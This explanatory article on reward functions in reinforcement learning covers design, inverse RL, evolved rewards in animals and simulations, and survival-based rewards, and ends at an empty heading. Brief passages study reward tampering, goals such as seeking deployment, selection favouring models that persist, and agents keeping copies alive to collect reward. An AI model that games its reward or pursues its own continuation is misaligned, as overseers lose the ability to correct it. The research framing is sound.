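# Reward identification in reinforcement learning: choosing and inferring what an artificial learner should optimise

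## What is a reward signal, and what does it take to identify one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour so that higher numbers come more often, without being given a list of correct moves. Engineers have used the method to play Go, race simulated cars and tune language models to human ratings. In each case the numbers come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action. The reward signal is the stream of numbers this function produces while the agent acts.

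Reward identification means either choosing the right reward function for an artificial learner or working out which reward function would explain someone's behaviour. Both tasks are hard, and the mathematics of learning does little to remove the difficulties. A small example helps show why.

### Two fields and a robot

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, the state has to include them. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

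Take a fruit-picking robot with two states, the near field and the far field, and two actions, stay and move.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near field | Stay | 1 | Near field |
| Near field | Move | 0 | Far field |
| Far field | Stay | 2 | Far field |
| Far field | Move | 0 | Near field |

The robot works forever, so its total reward could be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and with γ = 0.9 a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards, and the value function is the agent's estimate of this value for every state.

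Staying in the far field forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and staying in the near field is worth 10. Walking from the near field to the far one earns nothing on the first step and then 20, discounted by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The best policy is therefore to walk to the far field and stay there, which gives the near field a value of 18 and the far field a value of 20. No deviation does better, because picking for one more step before leaving the near field gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, and leaving the far field gives 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

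Whether the robot should move depends on the discount γ as well as on the rewards. Moving is better than staying only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.4, staying in the near field has a value of 1.67 and leaving has a value of 1.33, so the robot never goes to the far field, even though the rewards are the same.

A real learner does not have the table. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it replaces that estimate with

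(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions b available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all four estimates start at zero and each round corrects all of them at once, with α = 1. In the near field, staying looks better after the first round (1 against 0) and still looks better after the second (1.9 against 1.8). Moving overtakes it in the third, by 3.42 to 2.71. News of the far field's reward takes that long to travel back.

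### The same algorithm, learning to lose

If we negate every reward in the table, staying gives −1 in the near field and −2 in the far field, while moving gives 0. The same algorithm will then learn to walk back and forth for ever and pick no fruit, for a return of zero. Under the original table, this is the worst possible policy. Negating the rewards always reverses the goal in this way, because any policy that maximises −G minimises G.

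The Go program AlphaGo trained on a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. If the rewards for winning and losing were swapped, the same training would produce a player that gets steadily better at losing. Losing is difficult when the opponent is also trying to lose, and the algorithm would learn to do it as skilfully as it learned to win.

This happened by accident to a language model in the work behind OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Researchers were training the model to write text that human raters preferred when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that ties the model's wording to that of the original model, so the text stayed fluent, when normally it would have become gibberish. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model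 quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

### What the theory leaves out

The Q-learning formula takes the reward, r, as an input, and no step of the calculation depends on who wrote the reward function or why. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe the theory and its algorithms as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from a requirement that the rewards be bounded in size. They count this as a strength because one framework can cover thirst, addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain, but also as a weakness because it puts off the question of what makes a reward function good.

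Teaching materials also tend to cover reward design only briefly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, notes that sequential decision making "relies on the user to define the reward function" and gives the subject a short section. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls reward design one of the fundamental problems of the field but is, in its own opening words, a "short chapter".

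Practitioners mostly design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on autonomous driving and gathered first-hand accounts of how the rewards in eight publications were designed. In all eight cases, the researchers had started from a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. These omissions are serious because the discount factor alone can determine behaviour, as it does for the robot in the two-field example. Ten papers from one domain is a small sample, but *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also describes reward design in general as largely restricted to experts, who commonly proceed by trial and error.

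In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) divides the work into two problems. The RL problem is how to maximise a given reward signal efficiently. The reward problem is where that signal comes from, who designs it and how, and why one design might be better than another. Mathewson thinks the field has spent a great deal of effort on the RL problem and not nearly enough on the reward problem.

Even in Go, the rules do not fully determine the reward. Rule sets differ in rare cases on who has won, so the builders of AlphaGo had to adopt a scoring convention that a computer could apply to any finished board. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, people wrote the physics and also chose to reward keeping the pole upright. Sony's team, building an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo, first rewarded it for progress around the track. The agent would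 follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking, which they could do only because they already knew what good racing looked like.

Mathewson also responds to researchers who say that their job is to study algorithms and that any reward will do for that purpose. Mathewson answers that nobody can claim an algorithm works for every reward function when all the evidence comes from signals that the experimenters designed themselves. This seems right. Mathewson's further claim that toy problems actively delay work on the hard one is an opinion, with no measurement offered to support it. Others ask why nobody presses researchers in supervised learning, where programs learn from labelled examples, about where their labels come from. Mathewson replies that people do, and that dataset documentation now routinely covers this.

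Mathewson's answer to the question of where rewards come from is "Humans", which holds for every artificial environment that Mathewson knows of. It does not hold for animals, because natural selection fixed their primary rewards, such as the relief of hunger, before any individual began to learn.

### Where the number is computed

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back states and rewards. In this diagram, the rewards come from a critic, the part of the environment that evaluates the agent's behaviour. Cart Pole software works this way, since the code that simulates the pole also computes the reward.

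The diagram is misleading for animals, because their reward signals do not come directly from the outside world. When an animal eats, systems inside its body, including the dopamine system, generate the signal. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world outside the skin, and an internal environment, which is everything inside the organism except the learning system. The critic is part of the internal environment, so all rewards are generated inside the organism but still come from outside the learning system.

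Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards from reward signals. Psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as food, and "reward signal" for what reward neurons in the brain produce. Computer scientists use "reward" to mean the reward signal. The difference matters because the same food produces a stronger or weaker signal depending on how full the animal is. Muscles also count as part of the environment, so strictly the learner issues decisions and the body turns them into actions.

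Moving the critic changes what an experimenter can do, though the equations stay the same. When the critic is in the environment, everyone can compare different agents against a common standard, as Mathewson points out. Putting it inside the agent means that whoever builds the environment no longer has to write a reward, but it removes that common standard. In either case, the learner must not have free control over the critic, because a robot that could set r to any number would have no reason to pick fruit.

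### Reward, value and what the agent is after

Many learning systems also contain an "adaptive critic", which estimates values. It is part of the learner, and Singh and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with the critic that issues rewards. The warning is useful because people discussing what an agent "wants" tend to confuse three things: its reward function, its learned value function, and the goals it pursues once trained.

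In the two-field example, walking out of the near field has a reward of 0, the lowest number in the table, but a value of 18. The reward function is fixed and concerns only the present step, whereas the value concerns everything that follows, and the robot had to learn it from experience. In animals, learned values correspond to secondary rewards, which become rewarding because they predict a primary reward.

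An observer can easily mistake value for reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, vegetables are an instrumental goal, wanted as a means, and health is the terminal goal, wanted for itself. If the assistant mistakes vegetables for the terminal goal, it will keep serving them even though Alice would prefer a healthier ice cream.

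Mistaking values for rewards is sometimes harmless. If the fruit robot is rewarded with the fields' values, 18 for each step in the near field and 20 for each step in the far one, it still walks to the far field and stays there. But Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which mixing even a little value into the reward leads the agent to the worst available policy, as measured by the true reward.

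The goal that a trained agent pursues may match neither its reward function nor what its designer hoped for. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. Their innate reward function would score the drug as good if they took it, but their learned value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people with an addiction take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward function to agree with their value function. Artificial agents' goals could diverge from reward in other ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists some goals a trained AI might pursue, including high reward on the current task, reinforcement for each single action, or simply being deployed.

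### Choosing a reward and recovering one

Researchers use "reward identification" for two problems that run in opposite directions, and the sections below take up both.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) treat reward identification as a design problem, in which the designer knows what behaviour is wanted and needs a reward function that will produce it. They observe that many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour but some get the learner there faster, so the desired behaviour alone does not determine which one to choose.

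*MLREF* (2026), a paper on having language models write reward functions, gives the problem a formal statement. It takes an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a fitness function F that scores finished policies. For each candidate R the algorithm trains a policy π_R, and the solution is the candidate whose policy scores highest:

R* = argmax F(π_R).

*RDA* (2026) gives a close variant in which the score measures how well the behaviour matches an instruction, such as a text or video. Both definitions assume that something separate from the reward function judges the behaviour. If the judge is a person who has to watch the trained agent, each candidate reward function requires a training run and that person's attention. The eight driving teams who tuned their rewards by hand were in roughly this position.

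In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "reward identification" means recovering a reward from behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. The basic question, as Amin and Singh put it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is whether one can deduce the reward function that makes a policy optimal, given that policy and a known environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's two motives: to model how humans and animals learn, and to find a reward function that an artificial agent could use to behave successfully in a particular domain. The agent could instead copy the expert's policy directly, but they thought a reward function often gave "a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

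Many different rewards are consistent with the fruit robot's behaviour. Suppose an observer watches it walk to the far field and stay there, and knows that γ is 0.9 and that moving earns no reward. If staying earns a reward of a in the near field and b in the far one, the robot's behaviour is optimal whenever b ≥ 0 and 0.9b ≥ a. The true rewards, a = 1 and b = 2, meet these conditions, but so do 10 and 20, and 1 and 500. A reward of zero for everything also meets them, though it gives the robot no reason to prefer either field.

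## How did evolution settle what animals find rewarding?

Biologists use "fitness" for an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Natural selection acts on fitness, but no animal receives its fitness as a signal. A fox cannot sense how many grandchildren it will have, and it usually dies before that number is final. It can taste meat and feel the discomfort of hunger and the pain of a bite. These are primary rewards and punishments, which means they are in place before the fox learns anything. The fox becomes a good hunter because hunting brings food and ends hunger.

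Some of an animal's evaluations have to be innate, as Batali and Grundy argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996). To learn, an animal needs to judge whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. If it had to learn how to judge this, it would need another way of judging to guide that learning, and so on for ever. Batali and Grundy add that pleasure and pain are not properties of the physical world, so the tendency to enjoy what is beneficial had to evolve.

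Animals inherit what they find rewarding, so natural selection can shape it. Suppose an animal is born with a liking for a poisonous berry. The better it learns, the more berries it finds, and the fewer descendants it is likely to leave with the same liking. Selection acts on the animal's whole life, which the liking only partly determines. After many generations, the remaining rewards are those that correlated well enough with fitness where the animals' ancestors lived. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom, in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, note that evolutionary models usually assume that more reward means more fitness, although nobody has established a general relation between the two.

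Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, place fitness and reward on different timescales. They describe persistence, meaning survival long enough to replicate, as a living thing's terminal goal, and keeping warm or finding food as instrumental goals that serve it. In the usual picture, persistence operates across generations and the instrumental goals operate within a lifetime. These labels describe what the behaviour achieves. As a description of what the fox wants, they are the wrong way round, because it wants the meat for its own sake and may have no desires about replication.

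### The designer's problem

*What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) explains the difficulty by imagining evolution as a designer who must build an agent that can get by in some environment. Page warns that this is only a metaphor. Evolution has no purpose or foresight, but selection among random mutations keeps pushing towards fitness.

The designer might give the agent a list of instructions, one for each situation. The agent would recognise its situation and carry out the listed response. This works only when there are few situations, because in a rich world no two are quite alike and a small difference can change which action is best. Page compares such an agent to the characters in old video games, who seem intelligent until something happens that the programmers did not foresee. Even a crude description of the world produces too many situations to list, since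 30 yes-or-no facts about the surroundings combine into more than a billion.

Alternatively, the designer could give the agent the ultimate goal and let it work out how to achieve it. An animal would then have to calculate how every possible act affects its expected reproductive success, which Page considers absurdly demanding for any nervous system. It could not learn the answers from experience either. In the two-field example, the robot needed three rounds of learning before the far field's reward changed its choice in the near field, and that reward was only two steps away. Offspring arrive months or years after the meals and escapes that made them possible, and an animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it.

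The agent therefore needs to be guided by things that it can sense now and that have usually accompanied fitness, such as food in the mouth. The designer can then leave the choice of actions to learning.

### Reward as the relief of a bodily need

The most precise account of what these guides might be comes from physiology. Animals hold quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose close to certain levels, called set points, and this regulation is homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of it. Let H = (h₁, …, h_N) be the present state of the body and H* = (h₁*, …, h_N*) the set points. The drive is the distance between them,

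D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as a need grows. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

If an animal's only need is energy, with a set point of 10 units, then n = 4 and m = 2 make the drive the square of the distance between its energy level and 10. The reward for the same two-unit meal then depends on how hungry the animal is.

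| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Food is most rewarding to the hungriest animal, and eating past the set point is punishing. This pattern depends on n being larger than m. If both were 1, the meal's reward would be 2 at both of the lower energy levels.

A second need reduces the reward for meeting the first. If an animal is three units short of energy and has enough water, the two-unit meal lowers its drive from 9 to 1, a reward of 8. If it is also three units short of water, the same meal lowers its drive only from √162 to √82, a reward of about 3.7. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

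They also prove that an animal maximising this reward keeps its body stable. Along any path that ends at the set point, most of the terms in the discounted sum of rewards cancel, which leaves

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so an animal can collect more reward only by keeping later drives small. With γ = 0.9, an animal at 6 units that eats two two-unit meals in a row gets 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. If it first fasts down to 5 units and then eats five units at once, it gets −9 + 0.9 × 25 = 13.5. Without discounting, both paths are worth 16, so the animal would have no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward keeps an animal stable only if it discounts future rewards.

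An animal with this reward does not need to understand death to avoid it. It could hardly learn about death by trial and error, since a body that has passed 45°C does not recover. Each small step away from the set point is unpleasant, so the animal turns back. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, knew nothing about the value of any action and moved one unit at a time. Over 1,500 steps, none got more than 61 units from the set point. Whether a real animal would survive at that distance depends on its own limits.

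Digestion is slow, so the brain cannot wait for the drive to fall before it issues the reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the fall from taste and smell. In a 1969 experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water delivered by mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach through a tube, although both relieved their thirst equally well. Conversely, animals seek out saccharin for its sweetness, though it contains no energy. Sweetness was presumably a good guide to energy for their ancestors, which never encountered saccharin.

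Very palatable food can mislead an animal in a similar way. Keramati and Gutkin model this effect by adding a bonus T to the reward, which is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). With a bonus of 4 on each two-unit meal, the animal in the table would eat as if its set point were 11 for as long as the food was available.

Keramati and Gutkin say that their account covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty for future work. The account also doesn't cover curiosity and play, since a kitten that stalks a ball of wool restores no known bodily quantity. No theory built on a parent's own stability can explain why parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. For the needs the account does cover, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*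 extends it to dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends it to eating over longer periods.

As Hamidi and Deacon observe, homeostatic theories take set points and drives as given and leave their origin to evolution.

### Evolving a reward function in a computer

Researchers cannot watch a reward system evolve over thousands of animal generations, so they have simulated the process. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a small simulated world in which each agent had two neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a movement, and it learned during the agent's life. The evaluation network turned the same information into a number rating how good the agent's current situation was. Agents inherited the evaluation network, and it stayed fixed throughout their lives. An agent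 became more likely to repeat a move that raised the number and less likely to repeat one that lowered it.

Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment with their own settings. Their agents live on a 100-by-100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant supplies 100, and an agent with at least 60 units can use 50 to reproduce. Carnivores and walls damage an agent's health, and trees hide it from carnivores. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

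Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, and recorded when the last agent died.

| Type of agent | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together did best, as Ackley and Littman had found, but agents lasted only about 60 steps longer than with learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than walking at random. The type of policy mattered more than inheritance, because agents that used short lists of weighted rules instead of neural networks lasted about 200 steps longer. These runs are poor evidence that an evolved reward helps much, though 2,000 steps may be too few for a good one to evolve.

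Batali and Grundy criticised the original experiment for a different reason. Its evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these quantities already determined which agents died and which reproduced, which left little to evolve. They therefore built worlds that give agents no such inputs. Each world has 16 numbered states and four actions. In one of them, states divisible by four add 1 to an agent's fitness, states numbered one higher than those subtract 1, and the rest add nothing. The program uses the totals to choose the parents of the next generation, but the agents sense only the number of the state they are in, so any reward they learn from has to come from an inherited network.

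Useful rewards evolved, but learning reliably improved performance in only one of the three worlds. This fits Page's point about instructions, since 16 situations are few enough for a list of instructions to cover. The evolved rewards also differed from fitness in systematic ways. Batali and Grundy found that these differences often helped, for instance by building a good strategy into the reward.

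### Food, movement and poison

In these worlds the program still compared agents' scores and picked the parents. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) removed that step. Its agents are discs that move by pushing themselves around a walled, two-dimensional space and eat by touching food. Each piece of food supplies 1 unit of energy, while living and moving use about 0.002 to 0.003 units per step. An agent's chance of dying at any moment rises with age and falls with energy. Its chance of producing a child rises with energy, and the child appears nearby with 40% of the parent's energy.

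The child does not inherit any skill. Its policy starts out random, and it has to learn everything by reinforcement learning. What it does inherit, with small random changes, is two numbers, the weights in its reward function:

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force of movement).

Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, so at first food and movement had little effect on their reward. The population then settled at around 130 to 150, and a run of ten million steps covered 300 to 400 generations.

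In all five runs, the food weight evolved to be almost always positive, and usually above 4 out of a maximum of 10, even though nobody had told the agents that food was good. Kanagawa and Doya expected the movement weight to become negative, like fatigue, because movement uses energy. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two. The researchers guess that enjoying movement helps newborns, which have to explore before they have ever eaten, even though it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

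The surroundings also affected which rewards evolved. In a smaller space, where agents ate more than four times as much per step, food weights rarely grew large and movement weights showed no clear trend. Almost nothing evolved when all the food lay near the centre. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that in both cases food was so easy to get that differences in reward mattered little. When the food moved to another corner each time agents had eaten a thousand pieces, strong food rewards returned and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

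Then they added a second kind of food. When it supplied a fifth of the usual energy, its reward weight drifted to negative values in some runs and positive values in others. When it was poisonous and drained the agent's energy, its weight was positive in most runs. These agents had evolved to find poison rewarding, but they survived because they found normal food more rewarding and it was plentiful. Selection had fixed the weight for normal food, which determined whether agents lived, but let the less important weight for the second food drift.

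Fear can also evolve differently from run to run. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), a follow-up with predators, the prey in two runs evolved a positive reward for seeing a predator and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. In another run, two family lines with different rewards and survival strategies coexisted. Neither simulation supports the idea that an environment determines one correct set of rewards.

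### What "survival is built in" means

Kanagawa and Doya's agents have reward functions that include only food and movement, with no reward for staying alive. But an agent born with a strongly negative food weight learns to avoid food and starves, which removes its reward function from the population. An animal doesn't need to value survival, or have any concept of it, for survival to shape its rewards. Every one of its ancestors lived long enough to reproduce while pursuing some earlier version of those rewards.

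An artificial learner has no comparable evolutionary history, and it has no body that can fail. An animal with its food reward reversed would have starved, but OpenAI's language model kept training on its reversed reward until the run ended.

The learner also has no ancestors, so natural selection could not have corrected its reward function. An engineer supplies that function, as Hamidi and Deacon note, often for a task that did not exist a year earlier. The engineer can add a reward for survival, but must specify that correctly too.

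Simulations can give agents bodies and ancestors of a sort. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) explores evolving rewards for agents whose goals nobody can fully specify in advance. In *Habitats* (2026), the reward functions are small computer programs that evolve, each paired with a policy trained on it. People still design the environments in which this selection happens. Kanagawa and Doya chose rates of energy use that would let their populations survive. When they doubled the energy needed for movement, all ten test populations died out. They also limited what an agent could find rewarding to food and movement. In nature, nobody sets these conditions, and selection acts through everything that can kill an animal, including dangers nobody has thought of.

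### Developers as a source of selection

Artificial learners arguably do face selection. Developers abandon models that perform badly and build on those that perform well, and users move to products they prefer. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this formally by treating the deployed copies of an AI model as a lineage in which people's rewards determine which copies multiply. In each generation, the copies all face the same situation and choose between doing the task and following a rival objective. People reward the task with probability p, and a fraction f of the copies choose it.

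The simplest case already has an odd result. Suppose that only rewarded copies multiply. The lineage then grows in proportion to f when people reward the task and to 1 − f when they do not, so its long-run growth depends on

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. If people reward the task 90% of the time, a lineage that always does the task dies out the first time they want something else. The lineage that grows fastest does the task 90% of the time, although each copy would have a better chance of being rewarded if it always did the task (90% against 82%). Selection of this kind favours whatever mixture of behaviour matches people's habits of rewarding. That mixture need not be what is best for them.

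In practice, developers compare a few candidate models on tests and sales and keep the winner, rather than letting copies multiply in proportion to reward. This favours models that do well on whatever developers measure and customers notice. An advantage over natural selection is that developers can look ahead and reject a model for harm it has not yet done. Natural selection among models would favour those that persist, whether or not they were useful to people.

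But developers select among models, and the reward function is in the training code, not the model. When a bad reward function kills an animal, it is lost with the animal, whereas when a developer discards a bad model, the next one trains on the same reward function unless somebody realises the function was at fault and rewrites it. The eight driving teams did this by hand each time they disliked how their car drove. A fault that never shows up in the tests can pass from one version to the next indefinitely.

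## Can an artificial learner be rewarded simply for surviving?

An engineer could try to make up for a learner's lack of ancestors by rewarding it for staying alive. For a robot, that would mean keeping its battery charged and avoiding damage, and for a program, continuing to run. The simplest such reward is 1 for each step the learner survives.

A reward given simply for surviving is hard to learn from, because it is the same in every state short of death. A robot with a full battery gets 1, and so does a robot with a minute of charge left. The second robot gets no sign of trouble until the rewards stop. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives a reward that signals danger earlier.

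### From survival probabilities to rewards

Suppose an agent has a probability p₀ of surviving its first step, p₁ of surviving the next, and so on. Its probability of surviving all of them is the product p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product, but the logarithm turns one into the other:

log(p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …) = log p₀ + log p₁ + log p₂ + …

Yoshida sets the reward for each step to r = log p, where p is the probability of surviving that step. The rewards along a path add up to the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole path. Since a number's logarithm rises with the number, the path with the highest total reward also has the highest chance of survival.

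This reward is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise. It is about -0.01 for a step with a 99% chance of survival and -0.69 for a step with a 50% chance, so one step at 50% is as bad as about 69 steps at 99%. The reward would be minus infinity if survival were impossible, so Yoshida assumes that an agent always has some chance of surviving the next step.

The conversion is exact for any single path. But chance usually affects which path the agent takes, and then the expected sum of log rewards is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, so the policy with the highest bound may not be the one most likely to survive. Suppose one policy always leads to a path with a 50% chance of survival, while a second leads half the time to a path with a 90% chance and half the time to a path with a 20% chance. The second policy gives a 55% chance of survival overall,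 but its expected sum of log rewards is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first. A learner trained on log rewards would therefore choose the first policy and die slightly more often.

Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid. The agent's battery holds 100 units and loses one at each step. Two objects lie on the grid. One is food, which adds five units, and the other is poison, which halves the chance of surviving the step. The agent does not know at first which is which. Its chance of survival also depends on its battery level E, and is highest at 60:

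p = exp(−(E − 60)² / 1000).

Taking the logarithm gives a reward of −(E − 60)²/1000, which is 0 at a level of 60, −0.1 at 50 and −0.9 at 30. Apart from the poison, this reward favours the same behaviour as Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward with a set point of 60. An agent acting at random could not survive longer than 25 steps. The learner came to keep its battery near 60 and typically ate no poison, although it never received a positive reward for eating.

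Someone still has to supply p, the agent's chance of surviving each step. Yoshida assumes that the agent knows p and suggests that evolution might provide this knowledge. In the experiment, Yoshida wrote the formula, including the ideal battery level and the harm done by poison. An engineer must know what endangers a robot to write this reward, and working that out is already much of the work of designing a reward by hand.

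The sign of the reward can also cause trouble. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent which knows its environment treats death as the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and as the best if they lie between −1 and 0. This is because a dead agent receives zero reward, which is better than a negative one. Log rewards are never positive, so they can raise the same problem. Yoshida's derivation avoids it by scoring every path over its full length, as though the agent had lived through all of it. But if a programmer ends the calculation at death, a robot with a nearly flat battery has a reason to let it run out. Yoshida's test runs did end at death, and the agent learned to survive anyway, perhaps because the penalty for staying alive is almost zero near a level of 60.

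### Rewarding copies of genes

Yoshida's agent preserves itself, whereas natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, even if they die young. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for the survival of their genes. Simulating the evolution of a reward function is slow because every generation includes whole lifetimes of learning. Abrantes and colleagues instead write the reward directly and leave everything else to learning.

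At each step, a living agent's reward is the sum of the fractions of its genes carried by each living agent, including itself. If it shares the world with one agent that has three quarters of its genes and another that has none, it gets 1 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.75. When it dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later steps discounted. At γ = 0.9, this final reward would be 10 if it left one genetically identical relative that lived for ever. An agent can therefore gain by dying if its death helps its relatives enough. No animal could receive such a reward, because something outside the world has to count the genes.

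Their main environment is a grid with five founding agents, each with a different gene. Agents must eat one unit of food per step and can attack their neighbours and take half of a victim's stored food. An agent of fertile age with enough food produces an exact copy of itself. Each agent can see how closely it is related to those nearby.

The agents' behaviour changed in four stages. First they learned to stay alive and to attack everyone they met. Then they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, which filled the grid with relatives. Because they still attacked everyone, killings within families reached a peak. Next they learned to spare their kin, and the average lifespan rose to its highest level. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill them and take their food. The population grew and the average lifespan fell.

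Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. When they put the best families from both methods into the same world, those trained by reinforcement learning soon drove the others to extinction. CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where an agent's rivals also change, so this comparison does not show that learning beats evolution in general.

The self-sacrifice is the more important result, because it shows that rewarding "survival" can produce opposite behaviour depending on what is supposed to survive. Yoshida's reward gives an agent no reason to die for another, while the gene-counting reward does so whenever the agent's death would leave more copies of its genes alive.

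Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, study that arithmetic in a simpler setting. Biologists use "inclusive fitness" for the idea that helping relatives can spread an animal's genes. To model this, they reward each agent with its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes the two share. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. A purely selfish player never cooperates. With the added term, cooperating changes a player's reward by hb − c, so the player gains by cooperating whenever hb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to predict when animals will help their kin. If c is 1 and b is 2, agents should cooperate only with those that share more than half of their genes.

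The learners behaved as the rule predicts. In one experiment, 64 agents with different six-gene sequences played against one another and could recognise each opponent. They cooperated with opponents above the threshold and defected against the rest. In another, agents could not tell opponents apart but lived in communities of identical agents. They cooperated more when few of their games were with outsiders.

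A world with births and deaths has no table of payoffs, so Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards for it. Suppose an agent is alive with two identical copies of itself and two agents that share half its genes. Then another identical copy is born and one of the half-related agents dies.

| Reward | What it counts, weighted by shared genes | Reward after these changes |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Each distinct gene sequence still alive, once | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
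| Replication | Births minus deaths | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Combined | Every living agent | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |

Abrantes and colleagues used the combined reward. The longevity reward needs only one living copy of each sequence. Rosseau and colleagues still expect it to lead to reproduction, because no individual lives for ever. But software does not age, so an artificial agent could collect the longevity reward indefinitely by keeping a single copy safe. Rosseau and colleagues have so far tested only the prisoner's dilemma, but they plan to try the three rewards in a video-game world where agents forage and fight.

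### Populations that revise their own rewards

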